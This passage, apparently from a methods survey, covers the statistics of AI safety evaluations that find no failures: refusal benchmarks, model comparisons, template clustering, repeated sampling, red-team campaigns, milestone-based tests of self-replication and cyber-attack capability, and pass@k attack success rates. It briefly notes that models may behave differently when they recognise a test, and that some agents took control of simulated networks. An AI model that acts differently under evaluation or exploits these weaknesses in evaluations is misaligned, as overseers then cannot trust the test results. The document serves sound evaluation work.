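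Chen and colleagues nevertheless report narrower intervals when they include these trials, without assuming any such limit. For cardiovascular death, the interval is 0.96 to 3.28 with all 48 trials and 0.85 to 3.80 without the 25 that had no deaths. The narrowing is hard to explain, because their method searches for the underlying risks most favourable to each candidate odds ratio. It could always set the risk in a no-event trial near zero, where the trial has no influence, so including these trials should not narrow the interval. The computer search may have stopped too early, because its starting value for these trials was the lowest underlying risk seen in trials with events in both groups.

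The necessary assumption is explicit in beta-binomial models, which treat the risks in different trials as draws from a common distribution. The trials with events therefore help to determine what risks are plausible in those without, and no continuity correction is needed. Mathes, Schulz and Kuss (2026), in *A beta-binomial model respecting randomization*, simulated 120,000 meta-analyses in which 6% to 36% of studies had no events in either group. Their conventional comparison method, which uses a continuity correction, was the most biased and had very little power to detect a real effect. The beta-binomial models did better, although in some scenarios their 95% intervals contained the true value only 90% of the time.

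These simulations compare whole methods, so they cannot isolate the benefit of keeping the no-event studies. It is also unclear in which direction keeping those studies shifts the estimate. Friedrich and colleagues expected that including them would pull estimates towards no effect. But when Mathes and colleagues analysed 60 studies of strokes after heart surgery, the conventional method, which dropped 35 of them, gave the estimate closest to no effect.

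The assumption that all the studies share a common distribution may also be wrong. *ZIBGLMM* proposes a model in which some studies come from populations at extremely low risk. In that case, a study with no events may reflect its participants' low risk more than the effect of the treatment.

### Comparing two AI models

A safety comparison between two AI models has the same structure. Say that model A gives no harmful answers to 500 prompts and model B gives three. Fisher's exact test takes the three harmful answers as given and calculates how often all three would come from B if the models were equally risky:

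(500 × 499 × 498) / (1,000 × 999 × 998) ≈ 0.12

This p-value is roughly the chance of three tails in three coin tosses, so A's zero does not show that A is safer. For the same failure counts, the number of prompts hardly matters, and 0 of 5,000 against 3 of 5,000 gives the same p-value. B would have needed five failures to bring the one-sided p-value below 0.05. If both models answered the same prompts, the appropriate test is McNemar's, which uses only the prompts on which they differed and gives a p-value of exactly one in eight.

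Bowyer and colleagues consider Fisher's test too cautious for small evaluations and recommend Bayesian intervals. If all failure rates are assumed equally likely beforehand, the probability that B has the higher rate is 94%. Fisher's test corresponds to a prior that favours the opposite conclusion, which lowers the probability to 88%. Both results suggest that A fails less often, but neither is conclusive.

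Zero counts in two runs are even easier to misread than a zero count in one. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports repeat runs in which models wrongly rejected none of 20 valid items each time, and the test comparing the runs gives a p-value of 1. Each run alone is compatible with a rate of up to 14%, so this result does not establish that the rates are equal.

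To show that two models are about equally safe, testers must choose the largest difference they would tolerate, called the margin, and then rule out anything larger. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026), a study of whether a method for speeding up text generation affects safety, used a margin of three percentage points. That margin may suit common failures, but a model that gives harmful answers 2% of the time could count as equivalent to one that never does.

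Methods from medicine need care when applied to AI evaluations. If an old model has no failures on 10,000 prompts and a new one has none on 500, adding 0.5 to every cell makes the new model look 20 times as risky. Peto's method works poorly when risks differ greatly, which is quite possible between models. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, its 95% intervals contained the true odds ratio 84% of the time when that ratio was 3, but only 7% when it was 5.

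Developers often average results over several test suites, and may be inclined to drop the suites on which no model failed. For example, two models, A and B, might each be tested on ten suites of 500 prompts. Both have no failures on eight of the suites, and on each of the other two A fails twice and B fails four times. Averaged over those two suites, the failure rates are 0.4% for A and 0.8% for B. Over all ten, they are 0.08% and 0.16%. B's rate is double A's in both cases, but dropping the eight suites makes both rates, and the gap between them, five times as large.

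Dropping the suites that neither model fails also makes A's score depend on which model it is compared with. If a third model, C, fails on the same two suites and on three more, a comparison of A with C keeps five suites, and A's average falls from 0.4% to 0.16% although A's answers are the same. Keeping every suite fixes this, but a developer can still lower the average by adding suites so easy that no model fails them. Developers therefore have to choose suites based on how people will use the model, and they should do so before they see the scores.

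## Refusal benchmarks with no harmful answers

Even when testers choose test suites in advance, they still have to work out how much a clean result shows. For a model that gives no harmful answers to the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, Kaur calculates a 95% upper confidence bound of 0.57%, or one in 174, on its rate of harmful answers, using the formula from which the rule of three is derived. To conclude more from the result, testers have to ask how often a worse model would also have given no harmful answers.

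### The chance of a clean pass

A model that answers 1 in 1,000 prompts harmfully would get through AdvBench's 520 prompts without a harmful answer 59% of the time (0.999^520 ≈ 0.59). That chance is 0.5% for a rate of 1 in 100 and 95% for a rate of 1 in 10,000, so AdvBench would detect nearly every model with the higher rate but few with the lower one.

Suppose the testers want to know whether a model has a higher event rate *p*₁ or a lower one *p*₀. Dividing the probability of a clean run of *n* prompts at the higher rate by its probability at the lower rate gives the likelihood ratio:

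(1 − *p*₁)^*n* / (1 − *p*₀)^*n* = [(1 − *p*₁) / (1 − *p*₀)]^*n*

By Bayes' rule, the odds on the higher rate after the test equal the prior odds multiplied by this ratio. For rates of 0.001 and 0.0005 and 520 prompts, the ratio is 0.77, so someone who began with even odds would lower the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to 44%. For rates of 0.01 and 0.005, the ratio is 0.073, and the same person would lower it to 7%.

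The difference comes from the number of failures each rate implies. In 520 prompts, rates of 0.001 and 0.0005 give 0.52 and 0.26 expected failures, so seeing none is unsurprising at either rate. Rates of 0.01 and 0.005 give 5.2 and 2.6 expected failures, so seeing none is far more surprising at the higher rate.

Kaur solves these formulas for the number of prompts that a run with no harmful answers must contain. The last two columns below compare the stated rate with a rate half as high.

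| Event rate | Clean pass less than 5% likely | Odds shift tenfold | Odds shift a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

How large a shift is enough depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A regulator who starts from even odds, and who thinks releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, should ask for the hundredfold shift. AdvBench is too small to provide that shift even at a rate of 1 in 100, though it meets the other two standards at that rate. Showing that a new model fails half as often as an old one is harder still. Kaur finds that an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,700 prompts for each model.

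The largest of the eight suites that Kaur reviews has 2,100 items, and Kaur takes 100,000 as a practical ceiling. Under that ceiling, even a run with no harmful answers could not meet any of the three standards at 1 in 100,000. But the ceiling is an assumption about cost, and it is already too low for some tasks. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses an evaluation size of a million for school mathematics questions built from a single template, and gives an upper limit of 0.00053% on the error rate where a model made no errors. Software can mark sums at little cost, whereas identifying harmful answers requires a judge, and a million variations on one template test only a very narrow range of questions.

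Testers can also save trials by checking the results as they come in and stopping once the evidence is strong enough. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* that this saves up to 40% of trials on average when the capability is really absent. That would cut 29,956 prompts to about 18,000, which is still the same order of magnitude.

### A clean run against one harmful answer

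If one of the 520 answers is harmful, the binomial formula gives a likelihood ratio of

(*p*₁/*p*₀) × [(1 − *p*₁) / (1 − *p*₀)]^(*n* − 1)

The next table shows how strongly each result favours one rate over the other.

| Rates compared | No harmful answers in 520 | One harmful answer in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 13.7 times, towards the lower | 6.8 times, towards the lower |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | 1.7 times, towards the lower | 1.2 times, towards the higher |
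| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1.3 times, towards the lower | 1.5 times, towards the higher |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 1.03 times, towards the lower | 1.9 times, towards the higher |

When harm is very rare, a run with no failures is likely under both of the rates being compared, so it barely changes the odds between them. A single failure nearly doubles the odds on the higher rate, and can't do more because that rate is only twice the lower one. If the higher rate is 0.2%, testers should expect about one failure in 520 prompts, so finding one is weak evidence and finding none is stronger. For a benchmark of this size, Kaur estimates that the two results are equally strong evidence when the higher rate is 0.13%. This crossover point is inversely proportional to the number of prompts.

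Kaur concludes that a clean run carries 1.4 times the evidence of one failure when the higher rate is 1%. The arithmetic is right, but both results then favour the lower rate, because one failure is also fewer than expected at 1%. A failure favours the higher rate but carries less evidence than a clean run only when the higher rate is between 0.13% and 0.27%. These comparisons concern how often a model fails. One reproduced example is enough to settle whether a model can produce a certain harmful answer at all, which a clean run can never do.

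The 0.57% bound does not depend on any guess about the model's true rate, but both tables do. Kaur treats 1% as typical of leading models but concedes that there are few published estimates. The scoring rule alone can change the rate a lot. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) analyses published results for many models and counts an answer as a pass only if two judge models both gave it a perfect score. Under this rule, 67% of answers pass on HarmBench, another public set of harmful requests. If a third of answers count as failures, the probability of seeing no failures in ten prompts is only 2%. A developer may be worried about a much narrower event, such as a model giving detailed help with a biological weapon, and nobody has a good estimate of how often that happens.

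Defining the improvement as a halving of the rate matters less. If a rate of 1 in 1,000 is compared with zero instead of 1 in 2,000, a tenfold shift requires 2,302 prompts instead of 4,602.

### Prompts from the same template

So far this section has treated the 520 prompts as independent trials. But test writers often produce many prompts from a few templates, and a model that refuses one version of a request will tend to refuse the others. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, pooled AdvBench with HarmBench and removed duplicates and near-duplicates, which left 491 of the 520 AdvBench prompts. The filter compared only wording, so it would have missed prompts that ask for the same thing in different words.

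Survey statisticians measure the loss with the *design effect*, which Leslie Kish introduced in 1965. It is the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of an estimate, and for clusters of equal size it is approximately

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *m* is the number of prompts in a cluster and *ρ* is the intra-cluster correlation. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines *ρ* as the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. If prompts from one template are no more alike than any others, *ρ* is zero. If they always give the same result, it is one. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*.

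If AdvBench's 520 prompts came from 52 templates with ten prompts each, and *ρ* were 0.1, the design effect would be 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 and the effective sample size would be 520/1.9, or about 274. The upper bound for a zero count would then rise from 0.57% to 1.09%.

Kaur warns that this last step is only a rough guide, because 274 is not a number of real trials, and prefers a beta-binomial model in which templates take the place of drug trials. With *ρ* still at 0.1, the beta-binomial bound is 0.82%, the same as for a run of about 364 independent prompts. The design effect overcorrects in this case because it describes the variance of an estimated proportion, whereas the bound depends on the probability of seeing no failures. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) makes the same point with an example in which 1,000 rows of data are equivalent to 217 independent observations for estimating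 the median and 621 for the 95th percentile.

The correlation can be far higher than 0.1. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of industrial maintenance questions, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, and *ρ* averages 0.90 across 30 models. Its roughly 5,000 questions therefore carry about as much information as 130 independent ones. Safety prompts may be less repetitive, but testers cannot tell from a run with no failures, because there is no variance to divide between and within templates. They have to estimate *ρ* from a weaker model or a harder test that did produce failures, and assume that rare failures cluster in the same way as common ones.

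### Several answers to the same prompt

Testers can also enlarge a run by asking each question several times. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request nine times and comply the tenth. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, and at a temperature of zero the model always picks the most likely next word.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 15 biology requests that any well-aligned model should refuse, repeating each request five times. Seven models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, refused all 75 times. The published 95% interval for their non-refusal rate extends up to 4.9%, which is correct for 75 independent trials. If the five answers to each request always agreed, there would be only 15 independent trials, and the same formula would give an upper limit of 20%.

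Repeating the same item soon adds little new information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) shows that the effective sample size from repeating one item can never exceed 1/*ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation between repeats. In its main experiment, in which models graded answers, ten ratings of an item were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Refusals may vary more than grades do, but asking the same 15 questions a thousand times would still reveal very little about how a model responds to other questions.

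Sampling several answers per prompt can also make it unclear whether a rate counts prompts or answers, as in the model card that Anthropic published for Claude 2 in July 2023. According to Kaur, the developers sampled five answers to each of 328 harmful prompts. They reported four prompts on which the model's response was judged more harmful than a standard refusal, or 1.2% of prompts (95% interval 0.33% to 3.09%). They scored 1,640 answers in total but did not report how many were harmful. If one harmful answer was enough to flag a prompt, there were between 4 and 20 harmful answers, or 0.24% to 1.2% of the total. The rate per prompt is more useful for judging what a persistent user could find, while the rate per answer is more useful for predicting how many harmful answers users will receive.

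In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much a single pass through a benchmark can miss. They gave the 313 harmful requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark to five small models with public weights, and sampled one answer to each request at temperature 0 and then 10,000 at temperature 1.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one sample | Requests with at least one, 10,000 samples |
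|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The change in temperature and errors by the judge model may each explain some of the rise. Over 10,000 answers per request, a judge that wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests. Olmo's result suggests the error rate was lower. If the judge was equally reliable on every model, it wrongly flagged at most about one refusal in 50,000, which would explain no more than 18 percentage points of Llama-3.1-8B's 74%. Most of the effect therefore looks real, but these models may still give harmful answers only rarely, since one in 10,000 is enough for a request to count.

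The same pattern appears with fewer repeats in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, which tested four models on 90 prompts in 18 risk categories, running each prompt first three times and then 100 times. In the longer run, every model had fewer prompts with no failures, and failures appeared in categories that had shown none in the shorter run. Both runs used temperature 0, where answers should in theory never vary. Larsen found that even at temperature 0, 5% to 12% of prompts changed label between runs, partly because of hardware rounding differences and partly because the judge was inconsistent. At temperature 1, the range was 13% to 24%. The labels included partial compliance, so many of the changes were not from a refusal to a fully harmful answer.

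### Test prompts and real requests

None of these corrections helps if people ask for things that the test left out. A model that refused every harmful request in English and granted every one in Welsh would pass AdvBench, which is in English, however many times testers ran it. Its failure rate in use would be the share of requests that were harmful and in Welsh. Kaur states the general result that zero events on one distribution of prompts place no upper limit on the event rate under another, unless testers add an assumption that links the two. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) call their version of this the transport assumption in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, and point out that the test does not check it.

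If, for example, no kind of request is more than ten times as common in use as in the test, the event rate in use is at most ten times the rate in the test, and the AdvBench bound becomes 5.7%. If instead 99% of real requests resemble the test and nothing is known about the other 1%, the model could in the worst case fail on all of that 1%. The bound is then 0.99 × 0.57% + 1%, or about 1.6%, most of which comes from the untested requests.

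Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. By two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This gap is easy to over-interpret, because ordinary users mostly ask harmless questions and their event rate is probably lower than the rate on AdvBench. Deliberate attackers matter more for severe harms, but Kaur acknowledges that the comparison doesn't cover them and knows of no large public collection of their prompts.

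Changes in wording that a reader would barely notice can also matter. Angell and colleagues had another model reword the StrongREJECT requests without trying to trick the model being tested, and some of the rewrites changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the worst of 25 rewrites raised the estimate from about one in a million to 19%. Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

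Realistic prompts narrow the gap but bring back the problem of sample size. OpenAI simulates deployment to estimate how common behaviours are, and *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that this method loses resolution as behaviours become rarer. Most realistic prompts carry almost no risk, so a test needs a great many of them to include even a few dangerous ones.

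### Positive controls and sharper tests

A zero is also uninformative if the test could not have found a failure. Testers can check this with a positive control, by running the same test on a model known to have the fault. RefusalBench includes something close to one. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused only one of the 75 requests, so other models do answer the prompts that Claude and GPT-5.5 always refused. However, Weidener and colleagues detected refusals by searching for typical phrases, so a response without one was not necessarily harmful.

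A model as compliant as those three would have practically no chance of refusing all 15 prompts. But a model that complied with 1% of such prompts would refuse all 15 86% of the time. The control shows that the test can detect a gross failure, but it doesn't reduce the number of prompts needed to detect a rare one.

Kaur argues that a more discriminating test can avoid the need for those sample sizes. Suppose a team of experts runs a campaign of attacks, adapting each one to the model's last reply, and would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A failed campaign then cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine, because its likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9. It would take about 4,400 benchmark prompts to distinguish an event rate of 0.1% from 0.05% as firmly. But a high success rate against unsafe models isn't enough to make a failed campaign informative.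 If the team would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, a failure would cut the odds by a factor of only 1.5.

Kaur chose those percentages as illustrations, and a real team would have to measure its own. If a team succeeded in nine of ten campaigns against a control model, the exact 95% interval for its success rate would run from 55% to almost 100%. At the lower end, with the 10% figure unchanged, a failed campaign would cut the odds by a factor of two instead of nine. The second rate is harder to measure because it requires models that everyone agrees are acceptable. The control may also mislead if its fault is easier to find than a natural one, which could well be true of a fault the developers planted.

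In such a test, the whole campaign is one trial, even if an expert sends 100 adaptive prompts during it. A second campaign counts as a separate trial only if it starts from scratch, preferably with different people, because one team's campaigns will share its blind spots.

Unlike a benchmark, a campaign tests whether skilled people can get a harmful answer with a given amount of effort. Even a well-measured campaign provides little information about how often ordinary users will receive one. If the answer could help someone make a biological weapon, a single success could be disastrous, so whether skilled people can get it usually matters more than how often ordinary users do. For a common, milder harm, the developer needs the rate, and the prompt counts in the table still apply.

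## Capability tests in which every milestone attempt failed

Some dangers come from what a model could do on its own, such as renting servers and setting up a copy of itself. To test for them, developers give the task to an *agent*, a model connected to software that lets it run commands and use the web. The event is completion of the task, so a failed attempt is the reassuring result. But after ten failed attempts, the success rate could still be as high as 31%, at 97.5% confidence. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to get a much tighter bound from equally few attempts. Leading testers now usually run the whole task from start to finish instead, but the 2024 results still show how much an assumption can tighten the bound from a run of failures.

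### The milestone method

Phuong and colleagues divided each task into milestones that the agent had to pass in order. They started the agent at each milestone in a prepared state, as if it had already completed the earlier ones, and ran it ten times. For a task with *k* milestones, the probability of completing it is

P(task) = P(*M*₁) × P(*M*₂ | *M*₁) × … × P(*M*ₖ | *M*ₖ₋₁)

where each factor after the first is the probability of passing a milestone after passing the one before.

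Dividing a task into milestones helps because an agent is much more likely to pass each milestone than to complete the whole task. If an agent completes a task once in 10,000 attempts, testers need 10,000 attempts on average to see one success. If the task has four milestones and the agent passes each in one of ten attempts, testers need only ten attempts per milestone on average to see a success. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, show that dividing a task this way almost always makes the estimate of the agent's success rate less variable.

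One of the tasks, "Implement paper", had four milestones. Two Google models, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, each failed all ten attempts at all four. For each model, Phuong and colleagues reported an upper bound of less than 1 in 2,700 on the probability of completing the task in one attempt.

### From forty failures to 1 in 2,700

Phuong and colleagues used a Bayesian calculation with a uniform prior, which treats every success probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely before the test. After ten failures at a milestone, the 97.5% bound on its success probability *p* is the solution of

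(1 − *p*)^11 = 0.025

which is 28.5%. The exact confidence bound has 10 in place of 11 and comes to 30.8%, so the uniform prior has the same effect as one extra failure.

Multiplying the four upper bounds of 28.5% gives a bound of 1 in 152, which is too pessimistic because it puts all four unknown probabilities at their upper limits at once. After the test, each probability has an average of 1/12, and the product of the four averages is 1 in 20,736. Phuong and colleagues calculated the distribution of the product itself, and 97.5% of it lies below 1 in 2,700.

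The next table applies a uniform prior to the same number of failures with and without milestones.

| Record | 97.5% bound on completing the task |
|---|---|
| 10 failed attempts at the whole task | 28.5% |
| 40 failed attempts at the whole task | 8.6% |
| 10 failed attempts at each of 4 milestones | below 0.037% |

Without milestones, reaching 1 in 2,700 would take nearly 10,000 failed attempts at the whole task. The forty short runs can replace those attempts only if multiplying is justified.

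The low figure doesn't depend on the Bayesian method. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalysed the same record without a prior. If the agent had an 8.8% chance at every milestone, all forty runs would fail 2.5% of the time. Any other set of four milestone probabilities that makes forty failures at least that likely has a smaller product. The upper bound on the chance of passing all four milestones in one attempt is therefore 0.088^4, or about 1 in 16,600, which is lower than the published bound.

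### Prepared states and shared causes

The product formula is correct if every milestone is necessary and each factor describes agents that reached that point on their own. The tests instead measured agents that people had placed there. A person's tidy solution to the earlier steps may make the next step easier than the agent's own work would, or harder if the solution is unfamiliar to the agent.

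An agent that passes the first milestone may have an advantage that also helps with the rest. Suppose the agent finds a sound plan in 8.8% of sessions and passes every milestone in those sessions, but passes none in the others. Each of the forty test runs is a new session with an 8.8% chance of success, so there is a 2.5% chance that all forty fail. Multiplying the milestone success rates gives a 1 in 16,600 chance of completing the task, but the agent completes it in 8.8% of sessions. The product is too low because an agent that has passed the first milestone already has a sound plan and will pass the others, while an agent started from a prepared state is not given that plan.

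Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a version with two milestones. If a shared cause is present with probability *r* and determines the outcome of every attempt, the agent completes both milestones with probability *r*, not the *r*² expected if the attempts were independent. For *r* = 5%, the probability is 5% instead of 0.25%.

If testers can't rule out such causes, dividing the task doesn't help them. In 2020, Bishop and Povyakalo published a bound for software built from components that allows for any dependence between the components. For the forty failures, it gives ln(40)/40, or 9.2%, which is about 250 times the published figure and close to the bound that forty failed attempts at the whole task would give.

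### Tasks solved by another route

Højmark and colleagues tested the milestone method on ten tasks that an agent could sometimes solve, so they could compare its estimates with real success rates. The tasks involved running code and solving logic and maths problems, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They ran each task 100 times from start to finish and each milestone 100 times. They started the later milestones from the agent's own successful work instead of a human solution.

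The estimates were good when a full run counted as a success only if the agent submitted every intermediate answer in the prescribed order. The true success rate lay outside the 97.5% interval for one of the ten tasks. When any run with the right final answer counted as a success, the method consistently underestimated the success rate, and the true rate was outside the interval for seven of the ten tasks.

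The missing successes came from runs that did not follow the prescribed steps. An agent can fill in a crossword in many orders, for example, and can often fix a program's bugs in any order. Højmark and colleagues had chosen highly sequential tasks, which should have favoured the method, so the error may well be larger on an open-ended task such as breaking into a network. Ten tasks with moderate success rates cannot show how large the error would be on a task that no agent has completed. The error makes an agent look less capable than it is, which is the dangerous kind of error in a safety test.

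Phuong and colleagues also used a fallback method for milestones that the agent never passed. At each step the model proposed several continuations, ranked by the probability it assigned them, and an expert chose the first that seemed useful. Choosing the *i*th continuation multiplied the estimated success probability by 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)), so even choosing the first halved the estimate. If the expert chose the first continuation at each of 20 routine steps, the estimate would be about one in a million, even for a task the agent might complete nearly every time. Højmark and colleagues found that these estimates were far too low and bore little relation to the true success rates.

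### What the prior contributes

For a single milestone, the choice of prior matters moderately. After ten failures, the 97.5% bound is 28.5% under the uniform prior and 21.7% under the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice that gives more weight to probabilities near 0 and 1.

The effect on a whole task is larger and harder to notice. Uniform priors on each of four milestones produce a prior on completing all four that favors low probabilities, because a product of four numbers between 0 and 1 is usually small. Before the agent has made any attempt, the calculation gives a 97.5% upper bound of 34% on the probability of completing the task. With ten milestones, that initial bound is 0.8%. A developer could therefore get a reassuringly low bound by dividing the task into more milestones, without running the agent.

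Conservative Bayesian inference does not require a complete prior. The analyst states only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than a target *ε*. Many priors fit that belief, and the method uses the one that gives the least support to the reliability claim. Engineers used the method for software such as nuclear protection systems, whose operational tests normally end without a failure. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) extended it to driverless cars and to records with a few failures.

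Suppose the claim is that the failure rate is at most *p*, the record is *n* miles without a failure, and the analyst's confidence in the target is *θ*. The least favourable prior puts a probability of *θ* exactly at *ε* and the rest just above *p*, where the claim is false but a clean record is as likely as possible. The probability that the claim is true is then at least

*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)^*n*]

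In 2013, human drivers in the United States had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. Zhao and colleagues imagine a company that aims to make cars 100 times safer and wants 95% confidence that they are at least as safe as human drivers.

| Confidence beforehand that the cars meet the target | Fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| Not used (classical bound) | 275 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
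| 10% | 476 million |

With the 10% belief, the analyst needs more driving than the classical bound requires, because the worst-case prior assigns the other 90% probability to the cars being slightly more dangerous than human drivers. No amount of driving can support a claim that the fatality rate is below the target, since the analyst has expressed no belief about lower rates. The example assumes that the fatality rate stays constant over the miles driven, even though companies update their cars during testing.

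The same formula works for an agent that keeps failing a whole task. Under the classical bound, an evaluator needs 368 failed attempts to be 97.5% confident that the agent completes the task less than 1% of the time. An evaluator who is already 90% sure that the success rate is at most 1 in 10,000 needs about 150, and one who is only 10% sure needs about 590. For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest that this prior confidence could come from checking a simple safety system that can stop the vehicle. A basis for 90% confidence about an AI agent is harder to identify. The failures of earlier models are weak evidence because their successors are usually more capable.

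### From one attempt to a campaign

The bound of 1 in 2,700 applies to one complete attempt, but someone who wants an agent to finish a dangerous task can let it try many times. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use the "Implement paper" record to calculate how many tries the agent can make before the bound on the probability of completion reaches 1%. That number depends on what the agent loses when it fails.

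Let *B* be the number of attempts, each of them at a single milestone, and let *p* be the success probability at every milestone. If each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it must pass all *k* milestones in a row. A particular sequence of *k* attempts succeeds with probability *p*^*k*, and there are *B* − *k* + 1 places where the sequence could start. When success is rare, the chance of completing the task is therefore about

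*Bp*^*k*

If the agent keeps its progress, the *k* successes can fall anywhere among the *B* attempts. There are C(*B*, *k*) ways to place them, which is close to *B*^*k*/*k*! when *B* is much larger than *k*, so the chance is about

(*Bp*)^*k* / *k*!

Doubling the number of attempts doubles the risk in the first case. In the second, with four milestones, it multiplies the risk by 16.

For "Implement paper", *k* is 4, and the forty failures are consistent with *p* as high as 8.8% at every milestone. If failures erase all progress, counting the possible sequences shows that the risk stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts, and a more exact computer search extends this to 185. If the agent keeps its progress, the same record shows a risk below 1% for only ten attempts. An agent with an 8.8% chance at each milestone would have just under a 1% chance of finishing within 185 attempts if failures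 erased its progress, and a more than 99.99% chance if it kept its progress.

The simple formula for kept progress is only a rough approximation here, because it requires *Bp* to be small. For ten attempts, it gives a risk of 2.5%, while the exact risk is 0.8%. Both formulas describe the trend well when success is rarer.

Many real tasks fall between these extremes. An agent that writes a program usually still has its files after a command fails, but an intruder may have to start again if a defender notices and locks it out. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues model this with checkpoints, so that a failure erases only the progress made since the last checkpoint. Testers would need about 1,200 failed test runs to bring the estimated risk of completing four milestones over a million attempts below 1 in 10,000 if every failure erased all progress, and about 16 million if none did.

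These figures hold only if the agent's chance of passing a milestone never exceeds its chance in the test, whatever happened earlier in the campaign. The condition fails if the agent learns from its mistakes or finds a way around a milestone. It also fails for the agent that has a sound plan in 8.8% of its sessions. That agent needs only four attempts in such a session, so its chance of completing the task within four attempts is already 8.8%, whether or not failures erase progress.

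### Running the whole task

Google DeepMind now uses a simpler rule for hacking challenges, according to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Testers make between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and count it as solved if any attempt succeeds. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges that each tested an individual skill, though on two of those 11 it found a shortcut the designers had not intended. It solved none of 13 newer challenges that required a complete attack in several stages. At 97.5% confidence, the success rate per attempt on an unsolved challenge could still be as high as 31% after ten failures, or 1.8% after 200.

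Testers divide dangerous tasks into parts to see which skills a model has. *RepliBench*, for example, breaks self-replication into 86 smaller tasks in four areas. The five models it tested succeeded on many components, but *RepliBench* concluded that they were not yet a credible threat.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts how many steps an agent completes in a continuous attack on a simulated network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that an Anthropic model completed all 32 steps of one simulation in three of ten attempts, and averaged 22 steps. The model did not complete a second simulation, called Cooling Tower. By May, AISI had tested a newer version of the model, which completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The April result was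 a bound only on the capability of the version tested then.

AISI's hardest simulation, Zero Energy, has no planned route that testers could divide into milestones. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the agents were told to take administrative control of the company's research systems but were given no steps for doing so. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that these two newer models succeeded in every completed run, 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. A mistake in the network's setup made the task easier than AISI intended by letting the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer machines. A test that made breaking into those machines a milestone would have treated an avoidable step as compulsory.

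## Repeated-attempt curves and items never solved

When one success is enough to count a task as solved, as in Google DeepMind's hacking challenges, the score depends partly on the number of attempts. Evaluators can show this by plotting *pass@k*, the share of items that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. An item may be a maths problem, a programming task or a harmful request. A harmful request counts as solved when the model gives a harmful answer, and researchers usually call the share of requests solved the attack success rate.

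If testers make *n* attempts at an item and *c* succeed, the standard estimate of pass@k for that item is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

This estimate is the chance that *k* attempts drawn at random from the *n* include a success, so it works only if *k* is no larger than *n*. But an attacker can automate thousands of attempts at one request, and testing 159 requests 10,000 times each requires 1.59 million answers per model. Evaluators therefore often make about 100 attempts per request and extrapolate to more attempts at the same requests. Forecasting what happens on new requests is a different problem.

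### Why the average falls slowly

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. For any one item, this probability falls exponentially as *k* grows, but its average over items of different difficulty falls much more slowly, as three invented items show.

| Attempts | Unsolved, *p* = 10% | Unsolved, *p* = 1% | Unsolved, *p* = 0.1% | Average |
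|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% | 75% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 90% | 42% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0.004% | 37% | 12% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0% | 0.005% | 0.002% |

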